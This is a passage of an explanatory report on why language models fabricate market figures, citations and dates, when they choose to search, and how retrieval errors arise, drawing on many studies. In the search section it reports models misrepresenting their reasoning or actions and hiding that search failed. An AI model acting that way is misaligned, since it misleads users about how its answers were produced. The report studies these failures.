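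Telling a model not to invent things may not help much when it has to fill in required fields. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer people's feelings cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of the six models Usman tested, although each model had only ten trials.

Researchers sometimes press a model for a number on purpose. For *Total Recall?*, a 2025 working paper from the US Federal Reserve, Crane, Karra and Soto asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past values of four US economic statistics. At first the model often gave a range or no answer. The team then told it to give a single number and to estimate if it was unsure, and it supplied figures for quarters as late as 2027, although its training data ended in April 2024.

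In its written reasoning, the model treated these later values as its own forecasts. But the team used a second model to extract one number from each response, which left out the fact that it was a forecast. This was harmless in the experiment because the team knew what they had extracted. In a market analysis, the same step would turn an openly stated guess into a bare figure for 2027 that readers couldn't tell from a published forecast.

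### When the user also asks for sources

A user who doubts the $4.2 billion figure may ask where it comes from. A closed-book model has no document to cite, but a reference also follows a pattern, so the model can fill in an author, title, publisher and year just as it filled in the number.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, measured how often models invent references. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it in full, without web search. They looked up every title the models gave in four bibliographic indexes and counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no paper in any of them.

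Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated. The rate varied widely by model, from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Among the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. Opus 4.8's rate was low largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time, and the other 24 models each declined less than 3% of the time.

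Many references to real papers were partly invented. When a response named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and made up the rest. Other responses combined a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper. One gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

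Copying bad references from the training text explains little of this. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the team removed was itself a published fabrication. The models rarely reproduced it, and when they fabricated a reference for one of these passages, they generally made up a new one.

The rates may not carry over to market research, and Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the passages. Market report titles are also so formulaic that a model could compose "Global Smart Beehive Monitoring Market Research Report" from the pattern alone, and a report with nearly that title exists. A reader who searched for it would find a real vendor's page and might conclude that the $4.2 billion came from there, but might have to buy the report to check.

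### Why the digits look natural

In many collections of real figures, from company accounts to populations, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of numbers should therefore begin with 1, 18% with 2 and fewer than 5% with 9.

Steady growth can produce this pattern. At 14.3% a year, a market takes 17.2 years to grow from $1 billion to $10 billion. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion takes 5.2 of those years, but going from $9 billion to $10 billion takes less than ten months. The market's size therefore begins with 1 for 30% of the time, as Benford's law predicts.

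Language models learn from text full of such numbers. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao and colleagues found that the digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a large public collection of training text, closely follow Benford's law, under which low digits are more common than high ones. They then tested six open models on seven arithmetic tasks, such as division, solving equations and continuing a sequence, in which the digits 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers. All six models wrote too many low digits. Mistral-7B, for instance, often used 1 for more than 12% of its digits instead of 10%, and used 8 and 9 too rarely.

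The skew was stronger in the models' wrong answers. For each one, the team recorded the first digit that differed from the correct answer, and for Mistral-7B these digits closely followed Benford's law. This suggests that a model produces common digits more often when its confidence is low. In one example, a small Llama model was asked to double the last number in a list that ended with 1.81 and 8.26, and it treated 1.81 as the last number.

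Shao and colleagues tested whether this preference for low digits causes errors by switching off the 0.01% of neurons, the network's small computing units, that most favoured the digit 1. They switched them off only while a model was writing digits. On problems that asked for the nearest whole-number root, Mistral-7B's use of the digit 1 fell from 21.6% to 10.7%, but its accuracy stayed below 1%. Across four models and four tasks, accuracy changed by no more than 1.4 percentage points in either direction. The preference evidently causes some arithmetic errors, but not many. Shao and colleagues don't claim that the skew in the training text causes the skew in the models, since they didn't train any models on altered text.

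The experiment tested small models on arithmetic, not market figures. If the same bias affects invented market sizes, they will tend to begin with 1 or 2, as many real ones do, which could also affect whether digit tests can detect them. The bias could influence whether a model writes $1.4 billion or $8.4 billion. It has no obvious bearing on whether the model estimates the beehive market in millions or billions, which seems more likely to depend on what it learned about beekeeping and other markets.

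### What models remember of economic data

Models remember the best-known statistics very well. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for US economic data since 1990 without giving it any documents. For dates before its training data ended in October 2023, it was off by an average of 0.03 percentage points on the unemployment rate and 0.15 points on GDP growth. Its closing values for the S&P 500 were off by an average of 0.6%.

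These figures appear in many news stories, while the share prices of small companies appear in far fewer. GPT-4o's prices for the smallest fifth of companies were off by 25% on average, compared with 11% for the largest fifth. It gave no price for 36% of the questions about the smallest companies. For the years since 2014, that proportion was below 2%, but the prices it gave were still off by 15% on average.

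Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, found the same thing with company revenues, which are closer to market sizes. They assembled 197,011 questions, each about a US company's revenue in a given year, and counted an answer as right if it was within 10% of the true figure. Llama-3-70B gave the right revenue for 54% of companies in 2017 but only 6% in 1995. For a company with ten times the stock market value, the odds of a right answer were 2.7 times as high. The odds of a wrong figure were also 1.2 times as high, because the model was less likely to give no figure.

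A model may therefore be most likely to invent a figure when its training text covers the subject well but rarely includes the figure. For example, there is plenty of text about bees, hives, sensors and farm technology, but very little about how much people spend on hives with sensors.

A model can also merge figures that sources published separately. The US government publishes a first estimate of GDP growth and later revises it. When Crane and colleagues asked Claude for the revised figures, its answers behaved like a weighted average, with about 59% of the weight on the revised figures and 41% on the first estimates. They suggest that much of the training text doesn't make clear which version it contains. Such an average can be a number that nobody published. A model that merged the two firms' values for beekeeping equipment in 2024, $1.83 billion and $2.17 billion, might write $2 billion,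 which would look like a careful middle estimate even though neither firm made it.

Claude missed most of the quarterly swings in GDP growth and industrial production, but it recalled unemployment and recent inflation accurately. GPT-4o seems to have recalled GDP growth considerably better. Crane and colleagues think the models or the prompts may explain the difference, so neither study gives a general error rate.

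Dates seem to be harder for models than amounts. In *FactNet* (2026), Shen, Lai and colleagues put questions to GPT-4o about facts from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. For questions in English, its error rates were:

| Type of fact | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Dates | 34.2% |
| Relations, such as who married whom | 31.7% |
| Quantities | 16.5% |
| Geography | 12.8% |

GPT-4o declined fewer than 3% of the questions. The lower rate for quantities offers little reassurance about market sizes, because Wikidata's quantities are probably far better documented than spending on beehive sensors. The rate for dates matters more, because every market size in a projection is for a particular year.

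Other tests found the same weakness. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes a model that correctly named a number-one song but confused the dates of the charts. Newer models also confuse dates. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) describes one that correctly recalled Anna Sawai's Emmy win but dated the ceremony September 22 instead of September 15.

### Years the training data does not cover

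A market analysis usually starts from the latest year and projects forward, but a model's training data covers recent periods least. For most of the four statistics that Crane and colleagues examined, Claude's errors roughly doubled over the year before its training data ended. One likely reason is that books and academic papers about a period appear months or years later. For quarters after the training data ended, Claude's figures continued in a fairly smooth line from the last ones in the data. A projection with a constant growth rate is just as smooth, so a reader couldn't tell from the shape that the data had ended.

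GPT-4o also answered all 57 questions that Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked it about GDP growth, inflation, unemployment and government bond yields after October 2023, when its training data ended. Its average error on GDP growth rose from 0.15 percentage points before that date to 0.95 after it. *MemTrial* (2026) reports a similar break for investment returns. Every model it tested could recall returns from before the model's training data ended, but hardly any could recall later ones.

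A figure in the request can hide this break. For days after October 2023, GPT-4o's values for the S&P 500 were off by an average of 17%, and it gave no value for 62 of 354 days. When the prompt included the index's values on the previous two days, the average error fell to 0.6% and the number of missing answers to 35. These answers were close because the index rarely moves far in a day. The model got the direction of the day's movement right only 54% of the time, slightly better than chance.

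A user who writes that the beehive market was worth $3.7 billion in 2024 supplies the same kind of anchor. The model can add 14.3% to get $4.2 billion for 2025, which will seem reasonable next to the user's figure even if that figure is badly wrong. Asking the model to rate its confidence may not expose the problem. When GPT-4o rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, its ratings for the S&P 500 after October 2023 had almost no relation to the size of its errors.

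Testing a model's forecasts on past periods can overstate its skill, because the model may remember what happened. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o in its system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's question, to use no information from after 2010. For 98% of the later quarters for which it gave a figure, it still judged correctly whether GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026) found that ChatGPT's simulated forecasts for past periods were about as good as those from standard methods, but that its predictions of US inflation, collected before the official figures came out, were largely inaccurate and out of date.

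False memories seem to harm forecasts more than missing ones do. Bhaskara and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, recall the outcomes of past events and forecast similar future ones. Forecasts were worst when a model had misremembered the most similar past events, and the effect was about three times as large as when it remembered nothing about them. The study can't establish that the false memories caused the bad forecasts, since thin training data on a subject could cause both. But it gives some reason to prefer a projection built on openly guessed hive counts and prices over one built on a half-remembered market size.

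## When a model that can search does not

A web search could replace a half-remembered market size with a published one. Most chatbots can now search, but the model usually decides whether to, and it may instead write the whole analysis from what it learned in training.

### How the decision happens

The model's input contains the user's request and the product's system prompt, which usually describes the search tool and may include rules for using it. The model then writes its output fragment by fragment. If it writes a search query in the format the tool requires, the software runs the search and adds the results to the input. The model can then search again, answer or abstain. If it starts writing the answer straight away, no search takes place. Nothing in this basic design checks beforehand whether the model has learned the size of the beehive market.

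Developers have reasons not to make a model search every time. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, point out that needless searches take time, cost money and add irrelevant material to the input. The fee is small, at one cent per search for both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kale (2025) in *Look It Up*.

A report can also be written without a search because the model had no way to run one. The product may have no search tool, the tool may have failed, or a user, employer or researcher may have switched it off. A developer who builds a report generator on a model's API, the interface other software uses to reach the model, has to include search in the request, or the generator can't look anything up. Rewording the request can lead to a search only if the tool is available and working.

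The beehive report could read the same in all of these cases. A lack of links doesn't prove that the model didn't search, either. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations with the chatbot Grok and found that its answers cited fewer than 2% of the pages its searches returned.

A model that can't search should at least tell the user. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on GPT-5.2, describes a test in which every call to the browsing tool returned an error. GPT-5.2 Thinking misrepresented its reasoning or actions in 9.1% of its responses. In a test reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI counted final answers that didn't mention that search was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol gave such answers about ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra, but the ratio alone doesn't show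 how common the failure is.

A strict format can make such admissions rarer, as with the required fields in Usman's forms. In another test of GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. The model still attempted an answer 54% of the time when the format was lenient, and 88.8% of the time when the prompt had strict requirements, such as outputting only an integer.

### How often models search

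Amani and colleagues studied 171,264 conversations that 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated. ChatGPT searched in about 6% of its replies and Claude in about 3%. These shares cover the whole period of the data, during which searching became more common. Questions about travel led to searches more often than questions about health.

People use these products for different things, so the team also sent the same 1,000 opening messages to one model from each company, with search available. GPT-5.3-chat searched in response to 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash to 584, Grok-4.3 to 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 825. Someone who asks two of these models for the same market analysis could therefore get one report based on web pages and another based on memory.

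The products' system prompts could explain part of the difference, so the team swapped them between three OpenAI models. It used versions that other people had reverse-engineered and published, which may not be exact. With its own prompt, o4-mini searched for 634 of the 1,000 messages, compared with 478 when it had GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 with its own prompt and 169 with o4-mini's. With either prompt, o4-mini searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, so most of the difference between these two comes from the models themselves.

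### Recent news and time cues

Searching rarely is fine if the questions don't need it. Pathirage and Srijomkwan used 400 multiple-choice questions to test whether models search at the right times. Half were about widely known facts, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half were about details from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal's price had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. As far as the researchers knew, the models' training data ended before those dates. Every question included "not enough information" as an option.

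The tests covered five commercial products. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the recent-news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on about 20% of the recent-news questions, although 38 of its 39 searches led to the right answer. It didn't search on 152 questions and abstained on 90 of them. It may have a tendency to abstain, or it may detect a gap in its knowledge but not search to fill it. In a market analysis, the same behaviour would produce a statement that no reliable figure exists when a search would have found several.

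The *Net Awareness Score* (NAS) summarises performance on the recent-news questions. A response counts as aware if the model searched and answered correctly. It counts as unaware if the model didn't search and either answered wrongly, abstained, or answered correctly for a reason that didn't match the stored explanation. All other responses are neutral.

NAS = (aware responses − unaware responses) ÷ number of recent-news questions

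The score runs from −1 to 1. Mistral Small had 191 valid responses, of which 38 were counted as aware and about 135 as unaware, so its score was (38 − 135) ÷ 191, or −0.51. GPT-5 mini scored 0.72 and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.73.

These scores partly measure how sensitive the models are to wording. Of the 200 recent-news questions, 117 contained a time cue such as "2025", "November" or "recent", compared with one of the questions about well-known facts. Without a cue, the models searched less and their scores fell.

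| Model | Searched, with cue | Searched, no cue | NAS, with cue | NAS, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | −0.28 | −0.81 |

Pathirage and Srijomkwan report two mistakes in their set-up. They meant to tell every model to search only for current information "or for obscure facts you do not know", but GPT-5 mini's instructions lacked that sentence, which may have raised its search rate. Grok's instructions included it, and Grok still searched almost as often as GPT-5 mini, so the sentence can't be the whole reason for Mistral's low rate. Grok's instructions also contained a stray line about extracting invoice data.

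The other two products gave no usable results. The code recorded a search for every question put to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether or not it searched. Claude 3.5 Haiku often declined to answer after searching, and in 31 of 79 such cases the stated reason was that the date was in the future or fictional. The researchers suspect that a limit on output length or a faulty hand-over between two steps kept the search results out of its final answer.

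Some of the questions were faulty too. A few referred to "the article" without naming it, and at least one had a wrong answer in the key. Others were easy to guess. Without search, models were right on 69 to 79% of the recent-news questions they attempted. The researchers asked each model each question only once and chose the list of time cues after collecting the data. The drop without a time cue is large enough to take seriously, but the exact scores are not reliable.

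Kale tested four models in August 2026 on 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, such as who currently runs a company. GPT-5-mini searched for 87.5% of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 for 91.0%, GPT-5 for 92.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 93.9%. Without a search, they got every answer wrong. All the questions used the present tense, often with words such as "currently", so the rates measure how often models search when the wording suggests they should.

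High rates like these don't necessarily show good judgement about when to search. Kale also asked 783 questions about facts from before the models' training data ended, most of them tied to a particular year. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 87% of these questions, and GPT-5-mini on 78%.

### A market request without a date

None of these researchers asked a model for a market analysis, so applying their findings to one is inference. Like the questions without a time cue, the request "write a market analysis of sensor-equipped beehives" contains no year and no word such as "current". It also doesn't tell the model to search, so a model is probably more likely to answer from memory than if it were asked "what is the current size of the sensor-beehive market?"

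An instruction to look up obscure facts would, in principle, cover figures for the beehive market. But a model can follow it only if it treats the figure as unknown, and the sentence patterns of market reports make a plausible figure easy to write.

The model may still search, because newer models search more often than older ones and a request for a business report may itself prompt a search. The evidence that time cues prompt searches is weaker than it looks, because nobody asked the same question with and without a date, and the dated questions may have differed in other ways that led to searches. Adding "as of December 2026, and search the web first" to the request is still an easy precaution.

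A model writing a long report also has to decide many times whether to search. Amani and colleagues report that in the donated conversations, a reply that involved searching typically used between two queries (Claude) and four (Grok), while a market analysis might contain thirty figures. A model could look up the market size but write the regional shares and the 2032 forecast from memory, and a reader who saw links might assume all the figures came from the web.

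### Whether searching improves the answer

Amani and colleagues took the messages for which each model had searched, sent them again with search switched off, and had other language models score both sets of answers. The table shows average factuality scores out of 5.

| Model | Searched | Same messages, search off | Messages it chose not to search for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
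| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Searching helped three of the four models. Claude, which searched most, scored slightly lower on factuality with search than without, and its answers became more complete but less relevant. Frequent searching can't be the only cause of the lower factuality score, because Grok searched nearly as often and gained half a point. Claude's drop is also small for such a rough measure. The judge models' scores came within one point of human scores only 67 to 77% of the time. The team generally used a judge from the same company as the model under test, so comparisons between models are unreliable.

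All four models did best on the messages they chose to answer without searching. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are quite good at recognising when memory is enough. But those messages may have been easier, and the team didn't test whether forcing a search would improve the answers. The result is also an average over 1,000 varied messages, so a model can choose well on most of them and still skip the search on an obscure market.

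Kale found a similar pattern in the questions about older facts. GPT-5-mini was right on 94% of those it answered without searching, 86% of those with one search and 65% of those with two. Kale takes this as a sign that unnecessary searches can do harm, but the model probably searches more on hard questions. Comparing answers to the same question with and without search is more informative. When GPT-5-mini searched, 246 wrong answers became right and 26 right answers became wrong. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the numbers were 295 and 33. The two larger models also improved, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about how much. One shows a gain of 15 percentage points for GPT-5, and another implies about 37.

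Another option is to search every time instead of letting the model decide. For the 288 questions about current facts, Kale also built a system that always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 71% to 91%. GPT-5 had skipped the search on only 8% of the questions when it could choose, so missed searches explain less than half of the gain. The rest must come from differences in the queries, the search engine or the way the model received the results.

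A model's stated confidence doesn't reliably show whether it should have searched. In the same study, on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical gap between GPT-5-mini's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.10 with search off to 0.27 with search on. The model's answers improved with web access, but it became overconfident.

### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's published results for 2025 also favour browsing, but the figures available here are third-hand and therefore weak evidence. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays Mashable's account of OpenAI's documentation, gives hallucination rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, apparently without browsing. It adds that GPT-5.2's rate fell when browsing was on.

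OpenAI reported a factual error rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing on, in each of five subject areas. One was business and marketing research, the closest published test to market analysis. The prompts resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and a second model with web access checked the answers for factual errors. Such a grader can easily catch a wrong founding date for a company, but it may miss an invented size for a market that nobody has measured, because it would find no page with a conflicting figure.

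Even with an error rate below 1%, many reports can also contain errors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* notes that error rates are far lower per claim than per response, since most responses contain many claims. If the rate is 1% per claim and errors are independent, a report with 100 claims has a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

OpenAI's more recent safety reports don't distinguish between browsing on and browsing off when they describe their factuality tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, reports about 60% fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, including one of medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and found substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol. The company chose these prompts because models often fail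 on them, so the results can't be compared with the 2025 percentages.

OpenAI soon restored the original hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. But two Stanford researchers told Fortune that the model's safety report contains "barely any details about the evaluation" and does not even give the number of test items. OpenAI therefore has no current public figure for how much browsing reduces errors in business research.

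### Training a model to decide

Since models differ so much under the same instructions, their training presumably matters. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several scoring rules for small open models with access to a copy of Wikipedia.

When the model was rewarded only for correct answers, it learned to search for every question, because extra searches carried no penalty. It could have answered about 28% of the questions from memory. Under a second rule, a correct answer earned one point minus 0.05 for each search. This should still favour searching for obscure facts. If a model has a 2% chance of being right from memory and a 40% chance after one search, it earns an average of 0.02 points without searching and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 points with it.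 In practice, the models learned to search too little. When a version of Qwen2.5-3B skipped the search, it could answer correctly from memory only 36% of the time.

AdaSearch trains a model in two stages. The first stage trains it to answer questions both from memory and with search. AdaSearch then has the model answer each question several times from memory, and labels the question as answerable from memory if at least half of the attempts are correct. In the second stage, the model is rewarded for predicting that label. When it later receives a question, it first reasons about whether its memory is enough, and searches only if it concludes that it isn't.

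Letting the models decide when to search cut the number of searches by 34 to 38% compared with always searching. Accuracy fell from 38.1% to 36.0% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 40.7% to 39.0% for Llama-3.2-3B. Their judgement was still poor: when they decided that memory was enough, they were right about 45% and 53% of the time, respectively. The largest model in the study had seven billion parameters, so leading chatbots may do much better, and their developers may train them differently.

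The method also needs questions with known answers, because its labels come from checking the model's attempts against those answers. There is no agreed figure for the size of the sensor-beehive market.

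## How errors differ once sources have been retrieved

Several firms publish estimates for markets similar to the one for sensor-equipped beehives, so a model that searches will usually find some figures, but it can still report a wrong one. A *retrieval error* is a false or unsupported statement that results from how the model finds, reads, combines or cites documents.

### Where a wrong number can enter

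If the model searches for "smart beehive market size", some of the results will cover something else. If it uses the $2.17 billion for all beekeeping equipment as the value of sensor hives, the figure is real but describes a much larger market. Other pages may be false. A website could have published the invented $4.2 billion after a chatbot wrote it, and the model would then copy that figure accurately.

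Even a reliable page contains many numbers that don't answer the question. It may list sales for 2024 and 2031, for Europe and the world, in euros and dollars, and the model may pick a number with the wrong year, region or currency. *AfriEconQA* (Ajayi, Alaba and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions about 204 World Bank reports on African economies, which repeat the same statistics for different countries, years and scenarios. A search system gave each model the five best-matching passages. These included a passage from the right report for 96% of the 826 test questions, but included the evidence for the answer for only 50%.

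When asked for Somalia's inflation rate in 2024, the model gave 5.5%, an average from a neighbouring paragraph, instead of the expected year-end rate of 5.6%. The question didn't specify which rate was wanted, and requests for market figures are often just as vague. When asked how much of its GDP Malawi would lose in 2050 under a business-as-usual climate scenario, the model answered 15.7%, the figure for a different scenario, instead of 15.8%. Both errors are tiny, but using the wrong scenario for beehive sales could produce a much larger one.

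Retrieval still helped considerably. On questions about single facts, GPT-5.5's answers scored 0.17 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answer when it had no documents, and 0.76 when it had five retrieved passages.

A model can combine figures from several pages and produce an error that is in none of them. Suppose it applied the 12.3% growth rate for "smart beehive monitoring" to Global Info Research's 2024 estimate of $137 million for hive monitoring services. It would get $347 million for 2032, compared with $193 million at the firm's own rate of 4.4%. Both inputs are real and the arithmetic is correct, but neither publisher forecast $347 million.

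Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, found factual or citation mistakes in 62% of the sentences they sampled from one research system's summaries that merged several pages. The rates were 1% and 15% in two other systems, which summarised one page at a time. Different models wrote the summaries, so merging may not be the only reason for the gap.

The pages may also lack a number the report needs, such as North America's share of sales, and the model may supply one from memory. Or it may link to a page that doesn't contain the number. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, the citations failed to confirm 10 to 20% of the claims. One report stated that the UK competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024 and cited the authority's page, which gives the date as 3 November. Another gave the correct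 price of a takeover, $35 billion, but linked to a page that had never existed.

### Four differences from closed-book invention

| | Closed-book invention | Retrieval error |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model has no figure and writes a plausible one | The model finds, reads, combines or cites pages wrongly, or copies a wrong page |
| Evidence left behind | Only the report itself | Links, and sometimes a log of searches and pages |
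| Check that can expose it | A search for any source of the figure | A comparison with the cited page, then a check of that page's own sources |
| Remedy | Supply data, switch on search or let the model abstain | Correct the step that failed, for example by replacing a bad page or quoting the year and market definition |

A figure written without retrieved sources comes with no page to check it against. Failing to find a source doesn't prove that the figure was fabricated, because it may come from a paid report. If the model has retrieved a page, comparing the figure with that page can be conclusive. For example, if the page gives $137 million for 2024 and the model's report cites it for $137 million in 2025, the report misstates its source, and a reader can see this without knowing anything about the beehive market.

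The comparison tests only whether the report matches the page, so an accurate copy of a wrong page will pass. For example, the sentence "the market was worth $561 million in 2025" passes because it matches the vendor report that prices solar-powered smart beehives by the kilogram. A failed comparison doesn't prove that a number is false, either. The takeover price was correct even though its link was dead. To judge whether a market size is true, the reader has to find out how the publisher arrived at it. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

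### Impossible statistics among several sources

A model that reads several pages could in principle give less weight to a bad one. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether six models do this. In each trial, a model read a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The model then gave its own estimate.

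Pradhan and Goley varied how one source, an analyst, presented a number. The analyst gave the number alone, with a plausible method, or with that method and statistics that were either valid or impossible. One message with impossible statistics included a 95% confidence interval, a measure of an estimate's precision, that was only 0.06 percentage points wide for a sample of 2,400. The interval for a sample that size would normally be about four points wide.

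Their *Source Preference Index* (SPI) measures how far the model's estimate moves from the other sources towards the analyst:

SPI = (model's estimate − average of the others) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

A score of 0 means the model's estimate matches the others', and 1 means it matches the analyst's. In one trial, the others put customer retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval suspiciously narrow in its reasoning but still estimated 52 to 55%. The midpoint, 53.5%, gives a score of (53.5 − 82) ÷ (49 − 82), or 0.86.

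When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a plausible method raised the SPI and valid statistics raised it further. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that further rise:

(SPI with impossible statistics − SPI with method only) ÷ (SPI with valid statistics − SPI with method only) ≈ 0.74

The 74% applies only to the influence the statistics added. The analyst's total influence changed less. GPT-5.4's SPI was 0.48 with impossible statistics and 0.58 with valid ones, while Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.67 and 0.68, respectively.

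All six models criticised the impossible statistics when they were shown only the analyst's claim and told to review it. But they also criticised every valid claim, so Pradhan and Goley counted how often each model named the actual flaw. The rate was 95 to 100% for the claim about customer retention, 20 to 97% for one about public health and 0 to 23% for one about marketing.

The marketing result suggests that the models mostly couldn't find that flaw. The retention result is better evidence that they fail to use a skill they have. In the message thread, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the retention statistic in only 12 to 29% of trials.

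Instructions to check the statistics had mixed effects. A checklist naming the exact flaws to look for made Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 less influenced by impossible statistics, but also less influenced by valid ones. The paper calls this blanket scepticism, but that seems too strong for GPT-5.4, whose SPI fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. Users would also rarely know in advance which flaws to list.

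Market research pages seldom give confidence intervals, but they do give precise figures such as $155.78 million, sometimes with a paragraph about method. A model might give more weight to such a page than to a plainer and better one. This is an inference from an experiment that used short messages and older models.

### When the pages leave gaps

If an AI-written report gives no regional sales, the model may have missed them in the retrieved pages, or the pages may not contain them. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) treats this distinction as critical, because reading more carefully can't help when the figures aren't there. In that case, the model should decline to give those figures and answer the rest of the question.

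Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested models with three-part questions and reference material that often covered only one or two parts. In one case, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did so on about 90%.

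Mohammadi then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something. The rates fell to 0% and 6%, or to 2% and 9% when scored by a stricter judge model. The study had only 30 cases, all by one author, but the drop is far too large to be explained by how the answers were scored. Unlike the models that had to fill in Usman's required fields, Mohammadi's could leave a part unanswered.

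Even with the extra sentence, the models sometimes overstated the material. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". The stricter judge found an unsupported addition in 17% and 19% of the parts the material covered. In a market analysis, the same error would turn "could reach" into "will reach", or present an estimate for monitoring services as the size of the whole sensor-hive market.

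A false page is harder to guard against. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), Mohammadi replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and placed that passage among four that didn't contain the answer. Mohammadi reports that telling small models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. This is unsurprising, because no other passage gave the correct answer. A model is in the same position if the only web page it finds on sensor hives gives a false figure.

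### How much of an answer comes from the pages

Amani and colleagues measured how closely chatbots' answers follow the pages they retrieve. They split answers into claims and used language models to look for support for each. The citation next to a claim supported it in 30 to 46% of cases, and citations elsewhere in the answer supported many others. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search had returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15 to 20% had no support in any of these pages.

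Another model with web access then rated the claims' factuality out of 5. The table shows the average ratings for the conversations users donated.

| Where the claim had support | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation next to the claim | 3.47 | 3.92 | 4.40 | 4.17 |
| Another citation in the answer | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.35 | 4.31 |
| Retrieved but uncited page | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.16 |
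| None of these pages | 2.84 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.92 |

Unsupported claims scored lowest on all four products, though the estimates for Claude are imprecise. Claims from uncited pages scored about as well as those from cited pages, so a missing citation is a much weaker warning sign than missing support.

Amani and colleagues suggest that the unsupported claims probably come from parametric memory. Some could be the model's own calculations. Even when a page supports a claim, the model may have learned it in training rather than from the page.

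Only 1 to 2% of cited addresses were invented. Fabricated references were far more common in Topaz and colleagues' test without search. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a model with search can copy an address from its results instead of making one up. The more common problem with search is a real link that doesn't support the sentence it's cited for.

### Long reports with citations

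Research agents run many searches, read the pages and write a long report with citations, so their output is the closest to a full market analysis. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the facts attributed to them.

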